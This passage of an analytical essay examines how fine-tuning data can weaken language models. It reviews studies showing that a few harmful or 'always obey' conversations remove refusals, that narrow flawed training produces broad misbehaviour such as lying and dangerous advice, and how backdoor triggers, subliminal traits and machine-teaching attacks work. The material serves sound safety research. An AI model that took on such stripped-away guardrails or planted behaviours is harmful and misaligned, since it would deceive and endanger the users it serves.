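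Fine-tuning resumes training from the base model's weights and lowers the loss on the new data alone, as Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. The new data isn't pooled with the 15 trillion pretraining tokens, which affect the result only through the starting weights.

In the single-weight model from the previous section, a learner that pools all its data settles at the poisoned share, so with the figures above the weight w would end at 0.0000000013. Now suppose that the base model has already reached w = 0, the value that fits clean data, and then trains only on the customer's 100 examples, each of which moves w a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. After one example w is 0.1, after two it is 0.19, and after a hundred it is 0.99997, regardless of how much data the base model was trained on earlier.

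If the customer's 100 examples came first and 100 clean ones followed, w would end at 0.00003. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in their fine-tuning runs, where clean data that arrived after the poison removed a backdoor. In a fine-tuning service, the customer's data comes last unless the provider trains the model again afterwards.

Real networks show the same effect. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a very small language model four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing their digits, sorting the digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. When they had the model generate examples of the tasks it already knew and mixed these into the training data for the next task, a method called *replay*, it forgot nothing. They conclude that learning something new need not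 cause forgetting as long as the loss includes past data.

Bethune and colleagues found that replay, which means mixing original pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, prevented most forgetting even when that text made up only 1 per cent of the mixture. They ran 1,500 fine-tuning jobs, with models of up to 1.27 billion parameters and 12 kinds of text, and varied the share p of pretraining text. They measured forgetting by how much the model's loss on the original kind of text rose. In the formula they fitted, replay has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the size of the model by 1 + Bp, where B depends on the kind of text. For scientific papers B is 544, so 1 per cent replay is equivalent to a model 6.4 times as large, which cuts the main term for forgetting to about a quarter.

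The fraction that predicts forgetting in these experiments is therefore the share of old data in the current training run. When the run uses only a customer's file, that share is zero, no matter how many tokens the model was trained on before.

Replay barely helps when a model cannot fit both the replayed data and the new data, and this limit matters for refusals. In the single-weight model, if 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data pulls w back towards 0, w still settles at 0.99. A large network can usually fit both kinds of data, because knowing how to read scientific papers doesn't conflict with knowing how to read everything else. Marek and colleagues found the same conflict in a small model they trained close to its capacity, on 17,000 tokens per parameter. Even with replay, it could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, whereas a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter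 could improve without loss.

The conflict is harder to resolve when the file contains answers to requests that should be refused under the policy, because a model can't both answer and refuse the same request, however much spare capacity it has. The provider may still be able to limit how far the new behaviour spreads to other requests.

### Damage from order alone

The clearest example of why order matters is an attack that uses no bad data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order of the training examples. They left the data set and the model's design untouched, so the contamination fraction in the ordinary sense was zero. They found that an attacker could still stop the model from learning, or make it learn behaviour of the attacker's choosing.

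This works because stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, computes each update from the weights the previous updates produced. Suppose that, of 200 genuine examples, 100 pull the single weight w towards 0 and 100 pull it towards 1. If the examples are well shuffled, w hovers around one half. If all the examples favouring 0 come first, w ends at almost exactly 1, an error of about one half, even though every example is genuine and the proportions are right.

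Shumailov and colleagues' attacker works inside the training pipeline and writes no data, while a fine-tuning customer supplies examples but may have no say in how the provider shuffles them. The customer still has one fixed advantage of order, because the model trains on all of their examples after all of the provider's.

### Whether pretraining data are the clean share

The objection also depends on treating the 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text as a sample of the provider's policy, which would be a weakness even if the provider trained on everything at once. Most of that text is ordinary writing, which contains few examples of an assistant politely declining a request. The model learns to refuse from a much smaller set of later examples, which are the data that a harmful file contradicts.

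*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this difference in size for a model trained on three sets of data together: a huge one for pretraining, a small one for *alignment* (training the model to behave as its makers intend), and a still smaller one that disturbs it. As the disturbing set grows, the model's fit to each of the other two gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to that set's size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The size of the pretraining set therefore protects what the model learned in pretraining but not its refusals, which come from the alignment data.

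The proof treats a language model as an idealised program for compressing data and assumes a particular shape for the distribution of each set, so the factor of 1,000 is not a prediction for any real system. The team's experiments did find an effect in the same direction. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe conversations started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The team repeated the test on versions of one small model pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and those with more pretraining lost their safety faster at first. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account and attributes most of the reversion to examples whose replies differ greatly from what the aligned model would have predicted, which a token count weights the same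 as any other examples of equal length.

More pretraining can also weaken a model's other abilities after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter open model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same conversations. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was then up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. They did not see this in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of much smaller models, it did more damage the longer the model had trained.

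In the small models that both teams tested, the longer-trained versions were more fragile. They should have been safer if the right measure were the fine-tuning file's share of all the data a model has ever seen, because that share is smaller for a model trained longer.

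## What makes a training example corrupted

Before anyone can work out a contamination fraction, they have to decide which examples are bad. Kearns and Li could settle this by definition. In their model an example is bad if the adversary supplied it, even if the adversary happened to send something true and ordinary. By that rule every example in a customer's file is bad, including the insurance firm's thousand support conversations. A more useful count needs another rule, and there are at least five candidates:

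1. The example comes from the wrong distribution, not from the target.
2. Its label or reply is false.
3. Its content is harmful.
4. Someone chose it with hostile intent.
5. Training on it makes the model worse.

The dictionary emails used to attack SpamBayes count as corrupted under three of these rules, because they didn't come from the organisation's normal mail, a spammer wrote them to do damage, and they made the filter much worse. But they were correctly labelled as spam, and a list of dictionary words wouldn't harm a reader.

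A training example can count as corrupted by one test and not by another. If an employee accidentally files one spam message out of 10,000 messages as legitimate, the label is false, but the employee meant no harm and the mistake makes no noticeable difference. If a poison-control centre fine-tunes a model on accurate answers about lethal doses, every answer is true and well meant, but a filter for dangerous content might reject most of them.

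Experiments since 2023 suggest that the five rules don't usually pick out the same examples in real fine-tuning files, so the choice of rule matters.

### Harmful, obedient and ordinary files

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on three kinds of data. The openly harmful data paired requests that a model should refuse with replies that complied. The identity-changing data consisted of ten conversations that had no harmful content but trained the model to see itself as an assistant that always obeys. The ordinary data consisted of Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and helpful replies.

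The team then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning. The rates before fine-tuning differ because each data set came with its own standing instructions to the model.

| Training data | Passes over the file | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
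|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Defining corruption by content covers only the first two rows, although the identity-changing file did about as much damage. Defining it by intent covers the first three but misses Alpaca and Dolly, whose compilers wanted to make models more useful. Only a definition based on effects covers all five. Defining corruption as falsehood helps little here, because answers to dangerous questions can be correct.

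The content rule also gives different results depending on which tool or model applies it. Three automated moderation tools flagged between 17 and 27 per cent of the 100 openly harmful replies, while GPT-4 gave all 100 examples its highest harmfulness score.

The tuned models complied with kinds of requests that were not in their training files. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief on the same experiments, concludes that the training added no new bad behaviour but removed the guardrails over behaviour the model already had. If so, an example can do damage by removing guardrails, and a reader who inspects the example won't see that.

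Ordinary data does not always weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues found that Alpaca did more damage at a higher learning rate or with smaller batches. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama 2 model on film-review sentences at a low learning rate barely changed how often it gave harmful answers. But *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) identified 100 ordinary-looking examples that weakened Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety about as much as openly harmful data did.

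### Narrow bad training that spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

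The flawed code alone does not explain the result. In another version of the data, the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the original study found no broad misalignment. The model evidently learned something different when the user asked for the flaw than when the flaw was undisclosed. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version does misbehave, but only when the prompt contains cues from that training, such as a statement that the task is educational.

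Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same spread with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not with correct advice on the same subjects. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the tuned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that bad advice is easier to produce in the voice of a bad character. In their account, training then amplifies the whole character, including its other habits.

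### Looking for a threshold

If bad examples can be counted, there might be a share below which a file is safe. Wang and colleagues looked for such a share by mixing correct and incorrect replies in files of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the file was bad for subtly wrong health advice, and 75 per cent for insecure code. The bad-character pattern grew noticeably stronger at 5 per cent, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests at that level.

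Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations rather than with correct code. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent, at every mixture up to 90 per cent insecure code. The team then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code in the training data. With that instruction, the rates at 20 per cent insecure code were 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment appeared even at 5 per cent insecure code.

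So a file can be under the threshold on one set of questions and well over it on another. On some individual questions, the rate peaked at a moderate share of bad data and then fell as that share increased.

Training on clean data afterwards also had mixed results. Wang and colleagues took a model made misaligned by insecure code and trained it on correct code for 35 steps, after which 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues tried to realign their models with up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. These models also passed the standard questions, but still misbehaved when a prompt looked like code. The clean examples seem to have taught the models when to behave well, much as benign examples in the SilentCall experiments confined a backdoor to its trigger.

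All these rates depend on a judge, usually another language model. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a common rule that counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that such cut-offs are researchers' choices rather than properties of the models. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and different treatment of borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

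Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data that was odd but harmless. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.9 per cent counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic opinions, and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological material. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that the training data was anything worse than unusual. Dubiński and colleagues measured much higher rates, 22 and 31 per cent, though with different models and judges.

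### Equally bad examples with unequal effects

Counting bad examples gives each one the same weight. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. A safety classifier rated all of them unsafe. After training on the whole set, the model gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time.

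The team estimated how much each example had contributed to those answers. They then removed a fifth of the file and retrained the model, with 12 runs for each way of choosing the fifth. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55 per cent.

The least influential 20% of examples had therefore been lowering the rate, even though they were all bad advice. They were still harmful, since a model trained only on low-influence examples became misaligned. The fifth rule gives opposite results depending on the comparison, because these examples made the model worse than the base model but better than a model trained on the same file without them.

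What counts as a corrupted example also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the work on Qwen and Llama models and found that the most influential examples differed between families and sizes. An influence score worked best on the model that produced it.

Even when half the advice was good, estimating examples' effects was at least as good a guide to which ones to remove as classifying their content. The safety classifier, which rates content, separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The influence estimates, which measure effects, scored 0.917.

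A provider would like to know an example's effect before training on it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of over 5,000 questions about whether a given data set would make a given model worse in a specific way, such as more deceptive or more inclined to flatter. The models tested were given a description of the target model and a sample of 100 training examples. On a balanced set, where guessing gets half the answers right, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 per cent.

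A more elaborate system reached 69.7 per cent by combining ratings from an AI auditor, which could search the whole data set, with how often each fault had appeared in earlier training runs. That is well above chance, but a provider relying on it would still be wrong about three times in ten on a balanced set. The researchers measured the faults with multiple-choice questions, which they describe as a proxy for a model's behaviour in open conversation.

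### Numbers that carry a preference

*Subliminal learning* is the hardest case for finding bad examples by reading them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which comes from a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student is usually a copy of the same base model without the instruction. In some cases, the student then picks cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

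A continuation of a random list can't be false, and its content appears harmless. The teacher's owner may not know that the lists carry a preference. Their distribution differs slightly from that of lists written by a teacher without the instruction, but only someone who can compare the two models' predictions can see the difference. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that identified the positions where teacher and student would predict different tokens. When training skipped those positions, the student did not pick up the preference.

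Whether the lists change the student depends heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues used *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, whose size is called its *rank*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, 8.9 per cent of the student's replies mentioned wolves. Training at rank 32 raised this to 50.4 per cent, and smaller and larger ranks gave lower figures. When the team updated all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

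The effect also largely disappeared when the test used different standing instructions from the training. With no instructions, the rank-32 model mentioned wolves in only 12.9 per cent of replies. The effect never appeared for some animals or in Llama 3.1. For these reasons, Nief and colleagues call the phenomenon a fragile artifact. But the original study also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies.

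*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) extends the experiment to 30 traits and measures how data from a teacher with one trait affects the student's other traits. Related traits tend to change together, in clusters that recur across models and types of data. It too notes evidence that the effect is brittle.

By the fifth rule, the same list of numbers can be corrupted under LoRA at rank 32 and clean under full fine-tuning. A customer who uploads the list but doesn't choose the training method can't tell whether it is corrupted.

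### When a trigger is only a feature

Robust statistics treats bad data as outliers, points that don't look like the rest, and many defences against backdoors have borrowed this idea. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this approach cannot work without further assumptions, because a backdoor's trigger may be no different from a natural feature of the data.

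In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and kept the labels, which were still correct. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else, so the hat worked as a trigger. But a photographer who likes cats in hats could contribute exactly the same pictures. The two data sets would be identical, so no algorithm could flag the attacker's pictures without also flagging the photographer's.

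A backdoor can arise without an attacker in the training stage. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", with no change to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues produced something similar in language models, using fish, an ordinary cookbook topic, as the trigger. Fish dishes made up 20 per cent of one of their recipe collections and contained a poisonous ingredient, while all the other dishes were normal. GPT-4o trained on this collection gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

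Every defence therefore assumes something about the data or the attack. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, others that the trigger is small or that training on poisoned examples lowers accuracy on clean ones. The voting method, which trains many classifiers on separate parts of the data, works only if useful natural features appear in more examples than the attacker can supply. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that this holds for real data, where many useful features are rare.

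They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with some feature after training on exactly k examples that have it. The feature's strength is g(k+1) − g(k), the gain from one more example. A few pictures of a rare dog breed teach a model to recognise the breed, so that feature is strong, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, and a defender would have no reason to remove the trigger. Their algorithm has a guarantee under this assumption and worked against a range of standard attacks.

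But a data set that nobody has tampered with also has a strongest feature. Suppose the insurance firm wants its model to switch to a formal script whenever a caller mentions a bereavement, and writes 200 examples to teach it. This has the same form as a backdoor, with bereavement as the trigger. It differs from an attack in what the firm wants and whether anyone objects to the behaviour, neither of which is in the data.

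### The harmful ratio as a setting in an experiment

Researchers who test defences for fine-tuning services usually judge whether an example is bad by its content. In the standard model, described in a survey by Huang and colleagues, a fraction p of the user's file is harmful (the harmful ratio) and the rest is normal task data. The model covers users who want to break the provider's safety training and users who include harmful examples by accident. When p = 0, it reduces to ordinary fine-tuning.

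In the survey's own demonstration, the file contains 1,000 examples. A fraction p are harmful questions with harmful answers, and the rest are film-review sentences. As p rises, the tuned model gives more harmful answers, while its accuracy on film reviews hardly changes. This is a sensible dose-response experiment, and the file looks just like Huber's mixture with p in place of ε.

The resemblance is misleading when the customer is hostile. In Huber's model, ε limits the adversary because the adversary doesn't control the rest of the data. A hostile customer writes both parts of the file and can set p to any value, including 1. If an experimenter sets p = 0.1 and a defence holds, the result covers only customers who would choose that value.

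For a careless customer, p is closer to a real contamination fraction. A company that uploads its unedited support logs might include a few abusive exchanges, but it isn't trying to add more. Huang and colleagues consider accidental cases the more common kind. A defender could reasonably estimate how contaminated such logs tend to be and design for that, just as Kearns and Li's learner relies on an upper limit for the noise rate.

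*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which tests one defence in this way, also assumes that the harmful and normal examples cannot be separated. If a provider cannot separate them, it cannot measure p in a customer's file; the experimenter knows p only because they mixed the file.

The ratio also leaves out the number of harmful examples, which in the backdoor experiments mattered more than their share. Qi and colleagues' smallest openly harmful file had ten examples and a ratio of 100 per cent, but the same ten in a file of 1,000 would give a ratio of 1 per cent. In a file of fixed size, raising the ratio both adds harmful examples and removes normal ones, so the experiment can't show which change did the damage.

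Because p counts only harmful content, it is zero for Alpaca, the lists of numbers and the ten identity-changing conversations. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on two files with p = 0 raised its rate of harmful replies to 31.8 per cent in one case and 87.3 per cent in the other.

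## The sole supplier as a teacher

In the theory of corrupted data, a hostile customer's control over the whole file is the point at which learning fails. In *machine teaching*, a smaller branch of learning theory, it is the starting assumption. A *teacher* writes every training example and wants the learner to end up with a particular model. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines the problem as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and a given model. (Xiaojin Zhu, who wrote or co-wrote much of this literature, is not the Zhu who studied the Tukey median.)

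Researchers in this field call the model that the teacher chooses the "target model". *Goal* is a better word for it, because in the theory of corrupted data a target is a truth that no supplier can change.

### Two examples in place of a thousand

Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1. Items at or above the cut-off are positive and items below it are negative. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of getting training examples.

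If 1,000 examples arrive at random, neighbouring ones are about 0.001 apart. Their labels narrow the cut-off only to the gap between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, so reaching an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner that can choose which items get labelled needs only about 10, because each label halves the remaining interval.

A teacher who knows that the cut-off is 0.3 needs two examples, a negative one at 0.2995 and a positive one at 0.3005. Any cut-off that fits both is within 0.001 of the right one. Two examples are also enough to get within one millionth, though it would take about a million random examples to get that close.

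Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, named this kind of count the *teaching dimension*. The teaching dimension of a rule is the smallest number of correctly labelled examples that eliminates every other rule in the class. The teaching dimension of a class is the largest among its rules. The examples must work for any learner that fits its data, so the teacher and learner can't agree on a code in which, say, the seventh item stands for the seventh rule.

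A teacher who controls all the data may still need many examples. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,001 rules. One rule flags every item, and each of the others flags all but one, with a different exception for each rule. To teach a rule with an exception, the teacher only has to show the exception. To teach the rule that flags everything, the teacher has to show all 1,000 items, because each one eliminates only one other rule. Without that rule, the teaching dimension of the class would drop from 1,000 to 1.

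Goldman and Kearns used a class like this to show that the teaching dimension can be far larger than the VC dimension, which is 1 here. For other classes, the teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) shows that the teaching dimension is exponential even for fairly short formulas that combine features with only "and" and "or".

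### Learners that return a single model

Under Goldman and Kearns' definition, no finite set of examples can teach an exact cut-off on a continuous line, because a gap always remains between the nearest examples on either side of it. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, point out that this makes the teaching dimension infinite for a task that looks easy. Most training procedures return one model rather than every rule that fits, and a teacher who knows how they choose it can exploit that. Liu and Zhu therefore define the teaching dimension for a known learner as the size of the smallest training set that makes it return exactly the target model.

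They calculated it for three common methods that score an item by a weighted sum of its features. Ridge regression predicts a number, while support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression sort items into two classes. All three minimise the loss on the examples plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ pulls the weights more strongly towards zero.

Let S be the sum of the squared weights in the goal. For the simplest versions of these methods, ridge regression needs one example, an SVM needs λS and logistic regression needs λS/0.2785, with the last two rounded up. With S = 10, the counts are:

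| Strength of the pull λ | Ridge regression | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 36 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 360 |

The number of features does not affect these counts, and the examples can all be copies of one another. A teacher who only wants the learner to classify items correctly, whatever its exact weights, needs one example for an SVM or logistic regression, or two if the rule also has an adjustable offset.

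Ridge regression needs only one example because its labels can be any number, so the teacher can exaggerate the label to offset the penalty. Suppose the only feature has value 1 and the target weight is 1. From a single example with label y, the learner returns y/(1+λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, the honest label of 1 produces a weight of only 0.5, but a label of 2 produces exactly 1. An SVM or logistic regression accepts only two labels, and each example can offset only a limited amount of the penalty, so a stronger penalty requires more examples.

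The teacher has to know λ to exaggerate the label by the right amount. If λ is 2, the label of 2 gives a weight of 2/3. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher who is unsure of λ cannot teach the goal exactly with any finite training set.

### Steering from a starting model

Those results are about learners that take in a whole training set at once. Fine-tuning moves a base model step by step, which is closer to the problem in Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*. They looked for the shortest sequence of examples that takes a learner from a given starting model to a chosen one.

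The learner predicts a number from a weight vector w. After seeing features x with label y, it adds −η(w·x − y)x to w, where w·x is its prediction and η is the step size. The teacher may choose any x of length at most 1 and any y between −1 and 1. With η = 0.01, the shortest sequences that brought w to the goal of (1, 0) from three starting points had 151, 153 and 259 examples. A greedy teacher, who picks the example that brings w closest to the goal at each step, needed 219, 241 and 310.

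The gap can be much wider. To move the model from (0, 8) to (16, 0), the best sequence took 346 examples and the greedy one took 10,581. Lessard and colleagues explain this with the *one-step reachable set*, which contains every model the learner could become after one permitted example. From many positions, this set extends far in some directions and hardly at all in others. The greedy teacher makes fast progress at first, but then reaches a point where each example can move the model only slightly towards the goal. A better teacher avoids this by taking a less direct route.

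The step size η has an even larger effect on the first of the three tasks. The shortest sequence has 1,499 examples when η is 0.001, 75 when it is 0.02 and 3 when it is 0.4. The teacher supplies all the data in each case, so the contamination fraction cannot explain the 500-fold difference in length.

### Poisoning as teaching by an adversary

In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) treat a poisoner as a teacher with bad intentions. Their attack is one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the learner finds the model that best fits the data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the data to minimise the resulting model's distance from the model the attacker wants, plus the effort of changing the original data.

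One of their examples uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 values falls by about 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming. The attacker wants the line flat and may change only the recorded values.

The best attack depends on how the attacker measures effort. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the attacker adjusts almost every year by at most about 5 days. If it is the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker alters only the last year, by about 170 days. The fitted line is flat in both cases. An analyst looking for odd values would probably notice the second attack and miss the first.

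This second cost makes sense for someone tampering with another party's records. In *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Zhu (2018) allows the attacker to choose among all training sets of all sizes, but says the attacker's effort is usually measured as the distance from a clean data set. A sole supplier has no clean data set to stay close to, so this cost disappears and Mei and Zhu's attacker becomes a teacher. The supplier may still have to get the file past a provider's checks, but those checks apply to the file itself, not to how much someone has changed it.

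### A learner pulled towards its starting value

A one-number model shows what limits such a teacher. The base model is the number θ0. The learner trains on examples a₁ to aₙ, all from one supplier, and picks the θ that minimises

λ(θ − θ0)² + (θ − a₁)² + … + (θ − aₙ)².

The first term penalises moving away from the base model. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so λ(θ − θ0) plus the sum of the differences θ − aᵢ must be zero. If every example has the same value a, then

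θ = (λθ0 + n·a)/(λ + n),

and the model has shifted from its starting value by n(a − θ0)/(λ + n). With θ0 = 0, this is ridge regression with one feature that always equals 1.

Suppose θ0 is 0 and the provider rejects any example outside a permitted range. The supplier writes the entire file in every row of this table:

| Examples n | Pull λ | Permitted values of a | Models the supplier can produce |
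|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | −1 to 1 | −0.09 to 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 100 | −1 to 1 | −0.91 to 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | −1 to 1 | −0.09 to 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | −100 to 100 | −9.1 to 9.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | any number | any number |

The contamination fraction is 100 per cent throughout, but the supplier's power ranges from almost none to unlimited. If the target is also 0, the base model guarantees that the error in the second row is at most 0.09, even if the file contains no honest data.

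The pull has the same effect as adding λ clean examples with the value θ0 to the file. The ratio n/(λ + n), which is 9 per cent in the second row, then serves as a contamination fraction. But λ is a training setting, so a provider can raise it from 100 to 10,000 without collecting any examples.

The last row shows the same weakness as the ordinary mean. A supplier who wants the model to reach 5 when λ is 10,000 can submit a single example of 50,005. Minimising absolute distances instead of squared ones, with the same weight λ on the distance from θ0, removes this weakness because the learner's answer becomes a weighted median. With λ = 100, 99 examples leave the model exactly at θ0 however extreme they are, while 101 identical examples move it all the way to their value.

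Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, but it usually stops after a limited number of updates, which also keeps the model near its starting point. In the earlier single-weight model, each example moved w a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. Starting from 0, ten examples move w to 0.65 after one pass and to 0.995 after five. A customer who can set the number of passes can move the model further without writing new examples.

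### The reachable set

The last column of the table lists the *reachable set*, all the models a supplier could produce given the base model and the training procedure. The set depends on how many examples the supplier may send, what they may contain, and how training uses them. For sole suppliers, it is far more informative than the contamination fraction, which is the same for all of them. A provider is protected from every possible file only if every model in the set is acceptable.

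In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) studied a related idea for attackers who add poisoned data to someone else's clean data. They call a model reachable if some choice of poisoned data would cancel the clean data's gradient at that model, so that training would stay there. The set of reachable models never shrinks as the poisoned share rises, and it is largest when the attacker supplies all the data. Even then, some models may be unreachable because no permitted data would make training settle on them.

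How fast the set grows depends on the learner. In least-squares regression with no limits on the data, an attacker can reach any model with any positive share of poisoned examples, because a single example can pull arbitrarily hard. In logistic regression, a poisoned example can pull in the direction that matters by at most about 0.28. If clean examples pull the other way by 0.07 on average, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every four clean ones. The 0.28 limit also appears in Liu and Zhu's count for logistic regression, where the attacker's examples must offset the penalty instead of the clean data.

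A sole supplier has no clean data in the file to counteract, so this threshold disappears. But Lu and colleagues consider only where training could converge, not where it starts or how long it runs. In fine-tuning, these two factors may be the main limits on the supplier. Zhu suggests that limiting attackers' control over the learner could be a general defence, which amounts to shrinking the reachable set. A smaller set also restricts honest customers such as the insurance firm.

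### How far this carries over to language models

The exact results assume that the teacher knows the learner completely and the learner is simple enough to analyse. A language model has billions of weights, and a customer of a fine-tuning service may not know how the provider trains it. Nobody seems to have published an exact teaching dimension for a large language model by late 2026. Souly and colleagues planted one behaviour with 250 documents, but nobody has shown that 250 is the minimum.

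Some of these differences make the customer's job easier. A customer wants certain behaviour, which many settings of the weights may produce, rather than exact weights. In Liu and Zhu's results, the number of examples needed falls to one or two when the teacher cares only about the decision boundary. Gaps in the teacher's knowledge of the learner also matter less if the teacher can test the learner along the way. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher who gives a few examples, asks the learner for a prediction, and uses the answer to estimate λ. A customer can similarly test a tuned model and then submit a better file.

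The closest experiment on a language model is in Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. To test how precisely training text alone could control a model's weights, they tried to draw a QR code in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The code was a grid of 21 by 21 squares, each matched to one weight. A square was black or white depending on whether training raised or lowered its weight.

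A second model wrote paraphrases of Wikipedia articles. The team trained GPT-2 on them, calculated how much each paraphrase helped draw the pattern, and rewarded the second model accordingly. After 200 rounds, ordinary training on its paraphrases, in 96 steps of 1,024 texts each, produced a code that a phone could scan. In a smaller version that drew the number 67, the texts still looked like normal paraphrases.

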